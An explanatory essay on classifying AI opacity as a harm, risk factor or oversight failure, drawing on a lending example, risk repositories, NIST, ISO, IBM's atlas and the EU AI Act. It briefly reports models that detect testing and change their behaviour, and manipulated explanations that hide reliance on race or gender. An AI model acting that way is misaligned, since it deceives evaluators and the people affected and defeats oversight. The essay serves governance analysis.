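# Should AI opacity count as a harm, a risk factor or a failure of oversight?

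## What do opacity, harm, risk factor and oversight failure mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque when people who need to understand it, or how others built it and use it, cannot. These people may be customers the system has turned down, the staff who run it, or a court or regulator that has to judge the result. Catalogues of AI risks usually list opacity, often as "lack of transparency", alongside discrimination, fraud and accidents. But the catalogues, including the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from many sources, differ in how they classify it.

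Opacity could be a harm, meaning a loss or setback that people suffer. It could be a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes some other harm more likely or more severe. Or it could be a sign of an oversight failure, meaning that someone with the duty and power to check a system did not obtain, keep or disclose the information needed to check it.

A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide 10,000 loan applications a year. The model refuses 3,000 of them, 200 wrongly, and each wrongful refusal costs the applicant €1,000. The lender doesn't give applicants reasons for its decisions. If it did, they could spot and contest mistakes, and the lender would reverse half of its wrongful refusals in time to spare those applicants the cost.

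### Kinds of opacity

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, the audience's lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that even experts cannot understand. Writers had often conflated these sources. John Danaher (2016) admitted in *What's happening inside the black box?* that he had done so in his own earlier work.

Deliberate secrecy means that the operator withholds information it could reveal. Danaher gives two motives for this, and the lender could claim both. A firm may want to protect a trade secret from its rivals, as Google does with its search ranking algorithm. Or an operator may fear that people who know the rules will game them by entering whatever data gets them a better result.

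Even full disclosure leaves a system opaque to people who lack the technical knowledge to understand it. If the lender published its source code, most of the refused applicants couldn't read it. Nobody creates this kind of opacity on purpose. Teaching coding in schools and having academics and specialist journalists explain algorithms to the public would reduce it, but slowly.

Complexity makes systems hard to understand even for specialists. Large teams write programs, add old code to them and connect them to other programs, so tracing how the system produced an output takes a lot of work. Machine learning adds a deeper difficulty because programmers don't write the rules. The system derives them from examples, sometimes billions with thousands of properties each, and alters them as it trains. The finished rules may work well without corresponding to anything a person would recognise as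 a reason.

People who accept Burrell's division still disagree about which kind of opacity is hard to remove. Danaher thinks secrecy should be the easiest, since people created it and can undo it by changing secrecy laws or appointing auditors. He thinks complexity can be addressed only by redesigning the system. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* similarly argues that regulation and education can ease secrecy and ignorance, while complexity is inherent in machine learning. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) takes nearly the opposite view, that secrecy can be hard to remove and society may sometimes prefer to keep it, whereas a system equipped to explain its decisions could help with both ignorance and complexity.

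Some of this disagreement is about what counts as fixing opacity. An applicant who learns that the model marked her down for a debt she has already repaid has the explanation she needs, even if nobody understands the whole model, but only if that explanation is true. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards, describes manipulation methods that produce misleading explanations, which leave out race or gender and name more acceptable attributes regardless of what the model actually relies on.

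Whether a system is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, separate systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. A model is opaque in practice when, for instance, a specialist could understand any given part of it but lacks the time to go through all its weights, the numbers that training sets, and the developer may well replace the model before she finishes. A system is opaque in principle when no user or developer can understand it, for instance because it can rewrite its own program while it runs. Wood and Rebera think that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

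Other papers classify opacity differently. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two kinds, inherent and strategic. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes three, including a "deep" kind that has no counterpart in Burrell. Deep opacity concerns how much information a body of data contains, and whether new methods or additional data would change that.

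For most purposes the important line runs between missing information and a model nobody can interpret. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, its data, its maker and its use. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how the model produces its outputs. A system can have either without the other. (Usage varies here. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "transparency" for a grasp of how the model itself works, which in the vocabulary above is interpretability.)

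COMPAS, a tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque only because its workings are secret. According to Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, it is a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess if trade-secret protection didn't prevent it. Forced disclosure would fix that. Publishing every weight of a large neural network, however, would help hardly anyone understand it. Rost describes a harder case still, in which the most capable models detect that someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. An evaluator with full access to such a model's weights and training logs may still be unable to tell what it will do in ordinary use. Rost's full scheme of six kinds of opacity rests on six case studies that a single analyst rated, and Rost offers it as a set of hypotheses, but the contrast between COMPAS and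 a test-aware model does not depend on the rest of the scheme.

The lender's silence fits either description. It may have a one-page scorecard that it declines to show, or a neural network that its own analysts cannot read, and the applicant gets the same letter in both cases. An order to disclose would reveal how the scorecard works, but for the network it would produce only a very large file of numbers. This is roughly why de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, ends with two recommendations. The first is to give full transparency only to oversight bodies, because publication can expose private data, invite gaming and weaken firms' competitive edge. The second is for developers to make their models interpretable, by design or after the fact, because disclosing a sophisticated algorithm does little to make anyone answerable for it.

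### From risk factor to harm

Gipiškis and colleagues compile risk managers' vocabulary for causes and losses from the AI Act (the European Union's 2024 law on AI) and two international standards, ISO 31000:2018 and ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022.

| Term | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | How probable a harm is, combined with how severe it would be | EU AI Act |
| Harm | A negative event or social development that brings damage or loss of value to people, property and the environment | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022 |
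| Risk source | An element that "alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk" | ISO 31000:2018 |
| Risk management measure | A measure designed to lower risk, alone or together with others | Gipiškis and colleagues |

"Risk factor" is a plainer name for a risk source. Some standards use "hazard" instead, with essentially the same meaning. A "mitigation" is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm.

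The table takes its definition of harm from a standard because the AI Act does not define the term. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* contains 68 definitions, including one of risk that relies on the word "harm", but none of harm itself. To fill this gap, European standards bodies released a draft standard, *AI Risk Management*, for comment in May 2026. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. According to a note in the draft, interference "does not require any material or immaterial detriment whatsoever". For example, reading a person's private data without consent interferes with her right to privacy, even if nothing comes of it and she never finds out. The draft may change before it becomes a standard, but its current definition includes harms that the ISO wording in the table, which requires damage or loss, might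 exclude. Opacity is an obvious candidate for such a harm.

A risk factor leads to an event, and the event leads to a harm. Gipiškis and colleagues likewise place risk sources before harms in the causal chain. In the loan case, one risk factor is whatever makes the model err, such as thin data on self-employed applicants. The event is a wrongful refusal, and the harm is the €1,000.

The model would make its 200 mistakes whether or not anyone received a reason. Opacity adds to the harm afterwards, because an applicant who cannot see the mistake cannot get it corrected. The draft European standard accounts for this in a note to its definition of risk, where the probability of harm includes "the possibility to avoid or limit the harm". In other settings, opacity matters earlier. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that a lack of transparency can make it difficult to tell which technical failure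 is behind a given risk, and a developer who cannot find the fault will struggle to repair it.

A mitigation can act at any link in the chain. Better training data would reduce the model's errors, leaving fewer than 200 wrongful refusals. Giving applicants reasons acts between the refusal and the loss it causes. The mistakes still happen, but applicants get half of them reversed. Compensation comes last and reduces the applicant's final loss. A human reviewer who rechecked every refusal would intervene at the same link as reasons do, but could reduce the losses without the applicants learning anything. So a lender can reduce the damage that opacity permits without reducing the opacity.

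Real cases are more complicated than a simple causal chain. For Gipiškis and colleagues, a risk source can be a person's failure to act or a weakness in a mitigation. On that reading, a regulator's missed inspection is both a risk factor and an oversight failure, so the standard vocabulary doesn't fully separate the two. Causes can also form a loop. Schön and colleagues list technical opacity among the background conditions of environmental risk, separate from the mechanisms that spread the damage and from the damage itself. They also describe how opacity makes systems more dependent on their original developers, which strengthens the dominant firms and so weakens regulation. Under weak regulation, market pressure gives companies good reason to disclose less.

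### Three tests

With this vocabulary each classification can have a test of its own.

The test for harm is whether opacity would still leave anyone worse off if every later loss were prevented. Suppose a team of reviewers, unseen by applicants, catches all 200 wrongful refusals before anyone loses any money. Another 2,800 people are still refused, correctly, without being given a reason. An applicant who does not know that an old debt led to her refusal cannot pay it off and apply again, but that is also a later loss, so the test must exclude it. Any harm that remains is that an institution decided something important in her life without explaining why.

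Danaher divides complaints about algorithms into those about a system's outputs and those about its procedures. The remaining objection is about procedures, so it stands even when the outputs are flawless. People disagree about whether it describes a real loss, and the answer depends partly on how harm is defined. Under the ISO wording, the applicant would have to show damage or a loss of value. Under the draft European standard, the issue is whether withholding reasons interferes with one of her fundamental rights.

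Opacity is a risk factor if changing it changes the probability or severity of another loss. The loan case is constructed to pass this test, since half of the wrongful refusals stand only because the lender gave no reasons. The test requires another loss because opacity would otherwise pass automatically for anyone who already counts not knowing as a loss, as less opacity would always mean less not-knowing.

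The test must also specify who would learn what. Publishing the source code might reverse no refusals, while sending each applicant a one-line reason would reverse a hundred. Disclosure can also increase risk. If applicants learned the scoring rules in enough detail to game them, more borrowers might default, so secrecy mitigates that risk. Because the same opacity can raise one party's risk and lower another's, an entry that reads only "lack of transparency: risk factor" doesn't specify whose loss it means.

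An oversight failure occurs only when someone who had both the duty and the power to know or disclose something failed to do so. Rost uses a related account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which a body must be able to observe what an actor does, demand a justification and impose consequences. When a system is opaque, the body first loses the ability to observe, and so has little to question or punish.

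COMPAS shows how demanding the test is. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the tool's secret method. It let courts keep using COMPAS but required written warnings about its limitations and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. Rost finds that such tools are simple enough to audit and that no governance arrangement requires an audit. If nobody had a duty to audit them, nobody failed in that duty, however unsatisfactory the result, and the fault lies with whoever could have created that duty but did not.

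The facts of the loan case so far do not settle whether the lender's silence passes this third test, for oversight failure. It would pass if the law obliged lenders to give refused applicants a reason, and this lender's analysts could have produced one but management never asked them to. The silence also passes the test for a risk factor, and it passes the test for harm if the 2,800 correctly refused applicants lost something by not being told why. One omission can pass all three tests because a missing letter can be a loss to the applicant, a cause of further losses, and a breach by the lender.

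The tests can also give different answers. Without the legal duty, the silence would still let wrongful refusals stand, so it would remain a risk factor although nobody had failed at oversight. If a model makes no mistakes but a regulator with a duty to inspect its records never opens them, that is an oversight failure, even though an inspection would have changed no applicant's outcome. An unreadable model that picks the next song in a playlist may well meet none of the three tests.

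## How do AI risk repositories and standards classify opacity?

People who compile AI risk catalogues rarely run tests like these. They collect and sort what others have written, so how they classify opacity depends a good deal on their sorting rules. The MIT AI Risk Repository is the best example to study because its team has published its rules, its earlier drafts and most of its counts.

### How the MIT team built its repository

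In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected general lists of AI risks, excluding papers about a single type of risk, industry or place. Their searches, which began in April 2024, found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices which records to show next, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and website visitors continued to suggest others, 31 of which qualified. The fourth version of the database added the last nine in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

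The 1,725 risks are categories and subcategories copied, with their descriptions, from the 74 documents. Each entry shows that an author thought the category worth including. It doesn't record an incident or include a probability or cost.

Some of the lists covered how, when or why an AI system might become dangerous. Others covered outcomes, such as discrimination or fraud, without going into causes. The MIT team could not fit both types into one scheme, so it built a causal taxonomy and a domain taxonomy and sorted every risk by each. It built both through best-fit framework synthesis, which meant picking a published taxonomy, trying to sort a sample of risks with it, changing whatever didn't work, and repeating this until every relevant risk had a place.

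The causal taxonomy started from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). His eight pathways combined two moments (before or after deployment) with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently). The coders found "cause" too broad to apply because it also seemed to cover intent and timing. They ended up asking whether a human or an AI system brought the risk about, whether it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each of these three questions has an "other" option for unclear cases.

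The team started its domain taxonomy from a 2022 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues on the risks of language models. The paper grouped these risks into six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. None of the 20 subcategories within these areas was about opacity.

One member of the team sorted 100 risks into these areas and found that many did not fit. The most common of these concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, or their security. The team therefore added a seventh area, which included the category "Lack of transparency/interpretability" from its first draft. The category was numbered 7.3 until the team split the category for misaligned AI in two, which made it 7.4. The collection held fewer than 800 risks at the time and has since more than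 doubled, but it still includes this category.

Opacity thus entered the taxonomy with other topics that did not fit into Weidinger's six areas. Domain 7, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", now also covers AI systems that pursue their own goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliable performance, the welfare of AI systems, and problems arising from interactions between AI agents. These topics have little else in common, and the published history of the revisions contains no argument for grouping opacity with them.

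### What the definition contains

Slattery and colleagues say in their introduction that the domain taxonomy captures "consequent harms", but in their results section they say it catalogues "hazards and harms". "Hazard" is another word for a risk factor, so under the second description, including opacity in the taxonomy doesn't settle whether it is a risk factor or a harm. Their definition of AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" doesn't settle this either, because opacity is a state of affairs that may last for years without anything occurring.

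The definition of 7.4 runs to a single sentence. Taken apart, it looks like this:

| Clause | Kind of item |
|---|---|
| "Challenges in understanding or explaining the decision-making processes of AI systems" | Condition: this is opacity itself |
| "mistrust" | Mechanism, though it may lead to no loss at all |
| "difficulty in enforcing compliance standards" | Mechanism, working through regulators |
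| Difficulty in "holding relevant actors accountable for harms" | Mechanism, and arguably a harm to someone left without redress |
| "the inability to identify and correct errors" | Mechanism: the one at work in the loan case |

Mistrust is the hardest of these to classify. An applicant who distrusts a credit model that nobody can check may be right, and her distrust does not harm her. If doctors abandon an accurate diagnostic tool because they can't see how it works, patients lose its benefits, but that loss is a later consequence of the mistrust. The accountability clause more plausibly describes a harm, since someone who can find nobody to answer for an injury has arguably suffered a further wrong. Even in that clause, the word "harms" refers to damage that something else has already done.

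So the definition consists of a condition and four things that may follow from it, none of which is clearly a loss of money, health or freedom. By contrast, the definition for false information ends with people suffering "physical, emotional, or material harms", and the one for discrimination ends with unfair outcomes. Opacity is not the only risk factor on the list. Subdomain 6.4, competitive dynamics, covers races between developers that make unsafe releases more likely, and 6.5, governance failure, covers regulation and oversight too weak or slow to keep up with AI. The taxonomy can therefore put a harm, a risk factor and an oversight failure at the same level, and its numbering doesn't distinguish them.

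A longer note in the supplement attributes opacity to complicated models, huge training datasets and companies' reluctance to share proprietary methods. These causes match two of Burrell's three sources but leave out the audience's lack of technical knowledge. According to the note, users may lose confidence in a system, resist adopting it, misread its results or struggle to correct them. Auditors may be unable to check it for bias and accuracy or to reproduce it, and a "responsibility gap" may open where nobody can assess compliance. The refused loan applicant is subject to the model's decision but belongs to neither group, since the lender uses the model and the regulator inspects it.

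### How the coding rules shape the count

Subdomain 7.4 accounts for 3% of the risks in the database (roughly 40 to 50 entries) and appears in 30% of the documents (22 of 74). By comparison, unfair discrimination accounts for 6% of risks and appears in 63% of documents, while lack of capability or robustness accounts for 8% of risks and appears in 56% of documents. These figures depend on two coding rules.

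The coders must classify each risk as its author presented it, without reinterpreting it. This is a sensible way to summarise a literature, but it means the repository can't be used to determine whether opacity is a harm. It records how people write about opacity, including their confusions. For example, PromptRiskDB's *Degree of Transparency and Explainability*, a web page that reproduces an entry from the MIT data, is named after a quality that a system can have more or less of, and its text begins by defining transparency. The coders still filed it under "Lack of transparency or interpretability". Another PromptRiskDB entry begins with the lack of explainability in generative AI and then describes the difficulty users have in interpreting the output, so it combines a condition and its consequence in one item.

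The same rule produces an odd result in the causal taxonomy. The coders attributed 51% of the 7.4 entries to an AI system and only 20% to a human decision; the other 29% were unclear or a mixture. They marked 56% as unintentional, 44% as unclear and none as intentional. Yet a firm that hides a model to protect a trade secret gets the result it wanted, which meets the taxonomy's definition of "intentional". The most likely explanation is that risk lists describe opacity as a property of the technology and mention secrecy in passing, if at all. Taken as findings about the world, these codes would suggest that opacity is mostly an unintended result of AI systems, which does not fit COMPAS.

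The other rule concerns overlap. Slattery and colleagues accept that many risks belong to several domains, but the coders put each risk only in the most relevant subdomain. If an author had described the loan case under one heading, as an opaque model that wrongly refuses people who then can't object, a coder would have had to choose among three subdomains. One is unfair discrimination (1.1), since the team's note on it mentions wrongful rejections of loan applications. A refusal caused by thin data might instead go to lack of robustness (7.3), and the lender's silence would go to 7.4.

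The 3% therefore covers only entries in which a coder judged opacity to be the main point. The team also mentions opacity in its notes on other risks. Under governance failure, it writes that opaque decision-making makes it hard to work out who is liable, and that companies know far more about their systems than regulators do. Under loss of human agency, it describes organisations automating decisions in ways that are "opaque and difficult to challenge". Under the information ecosystem, it describes AI-driven filter bubbles as more opaque than older ones. In all three cases opacity acts as a risk factor because it makes another problem worse, and entries filed there don't count towards 7.4.

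A single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where that seemed useful. Slattery and colleagues say that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way, and that the repository doesn't capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. The missing interactions are the most serious gap for opacity, because calling opacity a risk factor is a claim about how it interacts with a harm.

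Some of the 22 documents with an entry under 7.4 already distinguished risk sources from harms. They include the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues and *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), by André Steimers and Moritz Schneider. The domain taxonomy puts their entries in the same list as outright harms.

AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists risk factors and harms under separate headings in its thematic taxonomy. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), MIT researchers and the Center have mapped more than 1,000 AGORA documents to other taxonomies, including one of AI risks. Separate headings are evidently workable for a large collection, though someone still has to decide where each item belongs.

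### NIST and ISO

Standards bodies write for organisations that have to act on risk, and this changes where opacity appears. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives opacity two quite different roles in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023).

One way NIST classifies opacity is as an obstacle to measuring AI risks. It lists "inscrutability" among the difficulties and gives three possible causes: limited explainability or interpretability, missing transparency or documentation, and uncertainty inherent in AI systems. The first two correspond to the uninterpretable model and the missing information in the loan case. The third is different because a lender could have a readable model and complete records and still not know how next year's applicants will differ from last year's.

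Inscrutability in this sense doesn't add to the damage directly. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 200 people but can't work out how often its model errs, so it doesn't know whether the figure is 50, 200 or 600. This is a measurement problem that leaves nobody worse off until someone relies on a bad estimate, perhaps by hiring too few people to handle complaints or by deciding that the model needs no repair. The opacity has then increased somebody's losses, so it meets the test for a risk factor.

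This makes NIST's version broader than the one in the MIT repository. An applicant who gets no reasons can't correct one mistake, whereas an organisation that can't measure its system is uncertain about all of that system's risks, including discrimination and security. That makes opacity hard to treat as just another risk on the same list. NIST's modest practical response, under the heading "Measure", is to tell organisations to document the risks and traits that they will not or cannot measure. A later reviewer can then at least look for that record and notice if it is missing.

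Opacity's other role is as the lack of a desirable characteristic. NIST lists transparency among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. To explain how these characteristics affect each other, it gives examples of systems that have some but lack others, including systems that are "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable", and calls all of them undesirable. This is where NIST comes closest to counting opacity against a system for its own sake, since it faults these systems even though their outputs are right.

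NIST still does not call opacity a harm. In the same sentence, it criticises systems that are transparent and secure but inaccurate, and it goes on to say that organisations must balance these characteristics against each other. A developer might reasonably give up some transparency to keep a system secure. Trading off the qualities of a product is normal, but it would be stranger to trade off injuries to the people the product is used on, at least without asking who agreed to the exchange.

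The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for how organisations manage AI. *Transparency & Explainability*, an anonymous web page that matches concepts across frameworks, links its topic to two parts of this standard, one on information for interested parties and one on documentation. Both parts are controls, or mitigations. On this reading, transparency is a remedy, and opacity is the result of not applying it. The page is weak evidence, because it has no named author and a link between two headings shows only that someone thought them related.

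Treating transparency as a control does have one practical advantage, because someone can check whether the organisation has done it. They can answer yes or no to whether the lender sends out reasons for its decisions, but not to whether its model is "opaque", at least until someone specifies to whom.

### IBM's ten entries

No other framework here divides opacity as finely as IBM's. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, define 67 risks of AI models for companies that are thinking of using them. Ten of the 67 are about opacity:

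| Where IBM places the risk | Entries |
|---|---|
| Training data | Lack of training data transparency; uncertain data provenance |
| Output | Non-disclosure; inaccessible training data; untraceable attribution; unexplainable output; unreliable source attribution |
| Non-technical | Lack of system transparency; lack of data transparency; lack of model transparency |

A stricter or looser reading would give a slightly different number. For instance, "Legal accountability" covers the difficulty of working out who is responsible for a model without good documentation, and one could easily count it as an eleventh.

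Bagehorn and colleagues group risks by where they originate, so the atlas is closer to a list of risk factors than the MIT domains are. Each entry has a description of the risk and a "concern" that explains why it matters. This separates the condition from its consequences, which the MIT definition combines. For "unexplainable output", the description is that explanations may be difficult, imprecise or impossible to obtain. The concern is that users, validators and auditors will struggle to understand and trust the model, and that wrong explanations may lead to over-trust. The MIT definition includes only mistrust. IBM's addition of over-trust matters because a loan officer who gets a plausible but false explanation is likely to let a wrongful refusal through.

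The concerns listed are still not harms. In most of the ten entries, the concern is that someone will find the model harder to understand, trust, evaluate or repair. Uncertain provenance may lead to "undesirable behaviors in the model", but the entry doesn't mention who suffers from them. Other entries in the atlas are more direct, stating that biased output can harm users and that people given incomplete advice may act on bad medical, financial or legal recommendations.

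Several of the ten risks also cause one another. Bagehorn and colleagues give inaccessible training data as one reason why a model's output may be unexplainable, though they list the two as separate risks. They also warn that non-disclosure, or not telling people that content is AI-generated, "can result in a lack of transparency". Lack of transparency is a consequence in that entry but the name of the risk in four others.

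The headings in the web version of IBM's *AI risk atlas* (2025) suggest still more kinds of item. The atlas lists non-disclosure under misuse, alongside deepfakes and disinformation. It puts unexplainable output and three related entries under explainability, and missing documentation on systems, data and models under governance, next to unsuitable or incomplete risk testing. The governance entries most resemble oversight failures, since someone in the organisation either wrote the documentation or didn't. The resemblance is only partial, however, because IBM doesn't say whose duty it was to write it.

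IBM has since extended the atlas to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as produce text, and added two more entries on opacity. IBM's *Unexplainable and untraceable actions risk for AI* (2025) covers agents whose actions nobody can explain or trace back to a source. IBM's *Lack of AI agent transparency* covers insufficient documentation of agents, which it attributes partly to trade secrets. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) mentions that agents had a category of their own by July 2026. In a separate guide to scaling AI, IBM divides the problems of agents into "risks" and "challenges", but the boundary is hard to follow. The guide lists "unexplainable or untraceable actions" and "lack of transparency" as risks, but "traceability" and "accountability" as challenges.

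### Reports without an entry

Some prominent documents in the MIT database include no risks from subdomain 7.4, which covers opacity. The database includes the 2024 interim and 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Slattery and colleagues found risks from 11 of the 24 subdomains in each edition, but neither included opacity. They did find it in a 2024 NIST document and in China's AI Safety Governance Framework.

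Bengio's group may still consider opacity important, because the MIT coders extract only risk categories. A report could spend a chapter on how little developers understand their own models, and treat that as background to every risk it lists, without being counted. An author who believes opacity is a risk factor has good reason to leave it off a list of harms, so the 30% of documents with an entry may be a poor guide to how many authors take opacity seriously.

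### Did opacity come from lists of ethical principles?

Opacity may appear on so many risk lists, despite fitting them awkwardly, because many organisations wrote principles for ethical AI before they wrote risk taxonomies. The principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for example, include transparency and explainability. An organisation can easily turn such principles into a list of risks by replacing each with its opposite, so fairness becomes discrimination, privacy becomes loss of privacy, and transparency becomes lack of transparency.

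If this is what happened, it would explain the awkward fit. Lists of principles mix things that are valuable in themselves, such as fair treatment, with safeguards that help secure them. The opposite of fair treatment is a harm to the person treated unfairly, while the opposite of a safeguard is only its absence, which may or may not hurt anyone.

The wording of these repositories gives some support to the view that opacity is the lack of something good. Only two of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains have names that begin with "Lack of", one covering capability or robustness and the other transparency or interpretability. Five of IBM's 67 entries begin that way, and four of those are about transparency. The entry "Degree of Transparency and Explainability" names a quality, but the coders filed it under the absence of that quality. *Transparency & Explainability* likewise matches the MIT category,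 which is a lack, directly to the OECD principle, which is a good.

Bagehorn and colleagues trace IBM's AI Risk Atlas to a white paper by the company's AI Ethics Board. When they explain why missing information about a model is a concern, they begin by saying that transparency is important for legal compliance and AI ethics. For hallucination, the concern they give is that false output can mislead people.

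Comparing which documents have an entry for opacity gives less conclusive evidence. In the coding by Slattery and colleagues, *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations*, *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* and *Trustworthy LLMs* all have one. Catalogues of harms often lack one, including *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, *Generating Harms* and all three taxonomies by Weidinger's group. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but there are exceptions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which covers 16 subdomains, has no entry for opacity, and neither does *The Ethics of ChatGPT*. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which comes from research on keeping very capable AI under control, has one.

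Opacity could also have entered the lists in other ways. Any risk manager would think of NIST's point about measurement without a list of principles. Other authors could have started from Burrell's paper or the *Loomis* case and chosen the same heading.

The evidence that risk-list authors copied this heading from lists of principles is therefore only suggestive. Copying would explain the similar wording, but the authors could also have met the same problem independently and chosen the obvious name for it. To show copying, one would need risk lists that cite a set of principles as the source of the heading. Even if the heading was copied, it could still name a real harm.

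The last column of the table below classifies each framework's wording by whether it treats opacity as a harm, a risk factor or an oversight failure. None of the frameworks calls opacity a harm outright. The MIT repository comes closest because of the list it puts opacity in.

| Framework | Wording | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository (Slattery and colleagues) | "Lack of transparency or interpretability" | Risk factor with its mechanisms, in a list of "hazards and harms" |
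| AI Risk Management Framework, on measurement (NIST) | "Inscrutability" | Obstacle to measuring other risks |
| AI Risk Management Framework, on trustworthiness (NIST) | "Accurate but opaque" systems are undesirable | Absence of a desirable trait |
| ISO/IEC 42001, as matched by *Transparency & Explainability* | Information for interested parties; documentation | Mitigation, which an opaque organisation lacks |
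| AI Risk Atlas (Bagehorn and colleagues) | Ten entries, including "Unexplainable output" and "Lack of model transparency" | Mostly risk factors; the documentation entries resemble oversight failures |
| International AI Safety Report, 2024 and 2025, as coded by Slattery and colleagues | No entry under 7.4 | Not listed as a separate risk |

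## What do laws treat opacity as?

Lawmakers have more freedom than taxonomists in how they classify opacity, because a statute can address it in several articles and for different reasons. The European Union's AI Act has at least five provisions that bear on opacity, and they treat it in different ways.

### Five provisions of the AI Act

Most duties in the Act fall on "providers", who develop an AI system and put it on the market, or on "deployers", the organisations that use it. The lender is a deployer, and also a provider if it built the model itself. Its model counts as high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes credit scoring. The dates below reflect the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

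| Provision | Role of opacity | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(2), definition of risk | At most a risk factor | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 13, information for deployers | A condition to reduce | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 14, human oversight | A condition to reduce, because it obstructs oversight | The same two dates |
| Article 50, disclosure to people | A breach in itself | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of content generators already on the market |
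| Article 86, right to an explanation | An interference with a right | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

Article 3(2) measures risk by the probability and severity of a harm, so opacity can raise a risk but can't be one. However, Recital 37 of the Omnibus lists "a lack of transparency" among the risks inherent to AI systems, alongside bias, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. These can all lead to harm, so under Article 3(2) they are risk factors rather than risks. The inconsistency has little legal effect, because recitals explain a law without creating duties.

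The European Commission's *AI Act* page is closer to the definition. As an example of why Europe needs rules on AI, it says that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it difficult to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. In this example, the unfair disadvantage is the harm, and opacity makes it hard to detect.

Articles 13 and 14 follow the same reasoning. Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its output. The transparency required depends on what the deployer needs. A neural network that nobody fully understands might comply if the lender's staff learn enough to know when to doubt a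 score. Article 13 covers only what providers owe to deployers, so it gives the applicant no rights.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Opacity weakens it, which makes opacity an indirect risk factor. Opacity could also be evidence of an oversight failure, but the fault may lie with the provider that designed an opaque system, the deployer that assigned untrained staff to supervise it, or both.

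A provider that ignores either article breaks the law and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to Article 50, so in one sense all three articles make opacity a breach. But a regulator has to prove different things to enforce them. For Article 13, it needs evidence that deployers could not interpret the output well enough, while for Article 50 it only has to show that a required notice or label is missing.

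Article 50 covers chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content, and systems that infer people's emotions or sort them by their biometric data. People must be told that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, or that a realistic video is artificial. The legislators were worried about deception and impersonation, but a company can break the rule without deceiving anyone. The article also requires very little information, because a notice that AI is present doesn't explain how the system works. If the lender took applications through a chatbot, it would have to tell applicants that they were talking to one. The model that then scores the application would usually fall outside Article 50, because the applicant never interacts with it.

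The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) describe the systems under Article 50 as "posing transparency risks" and make them one of the Act's four risk categories. The name is odd because the other categories rank systems by how much damage they might do, while this one refers to information that people may lack. A system can also be both high-risk and subject to Article 50, so the four categories are not really steps on one scale.

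### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to treating opacity as a harm. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the text, which lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that used an AI system's output to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III systems, and it applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way she considers bad for her health, safety or fundamental rights.

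An applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 86 without showing that the decision was wrong. If a loan refusal is significant enough, all 3,000 refused applicants could ask for one, including the 2,800 whom the model refused correctly. A lender does not infringe Article 86 by giving no explanation to applicants who don't ask.

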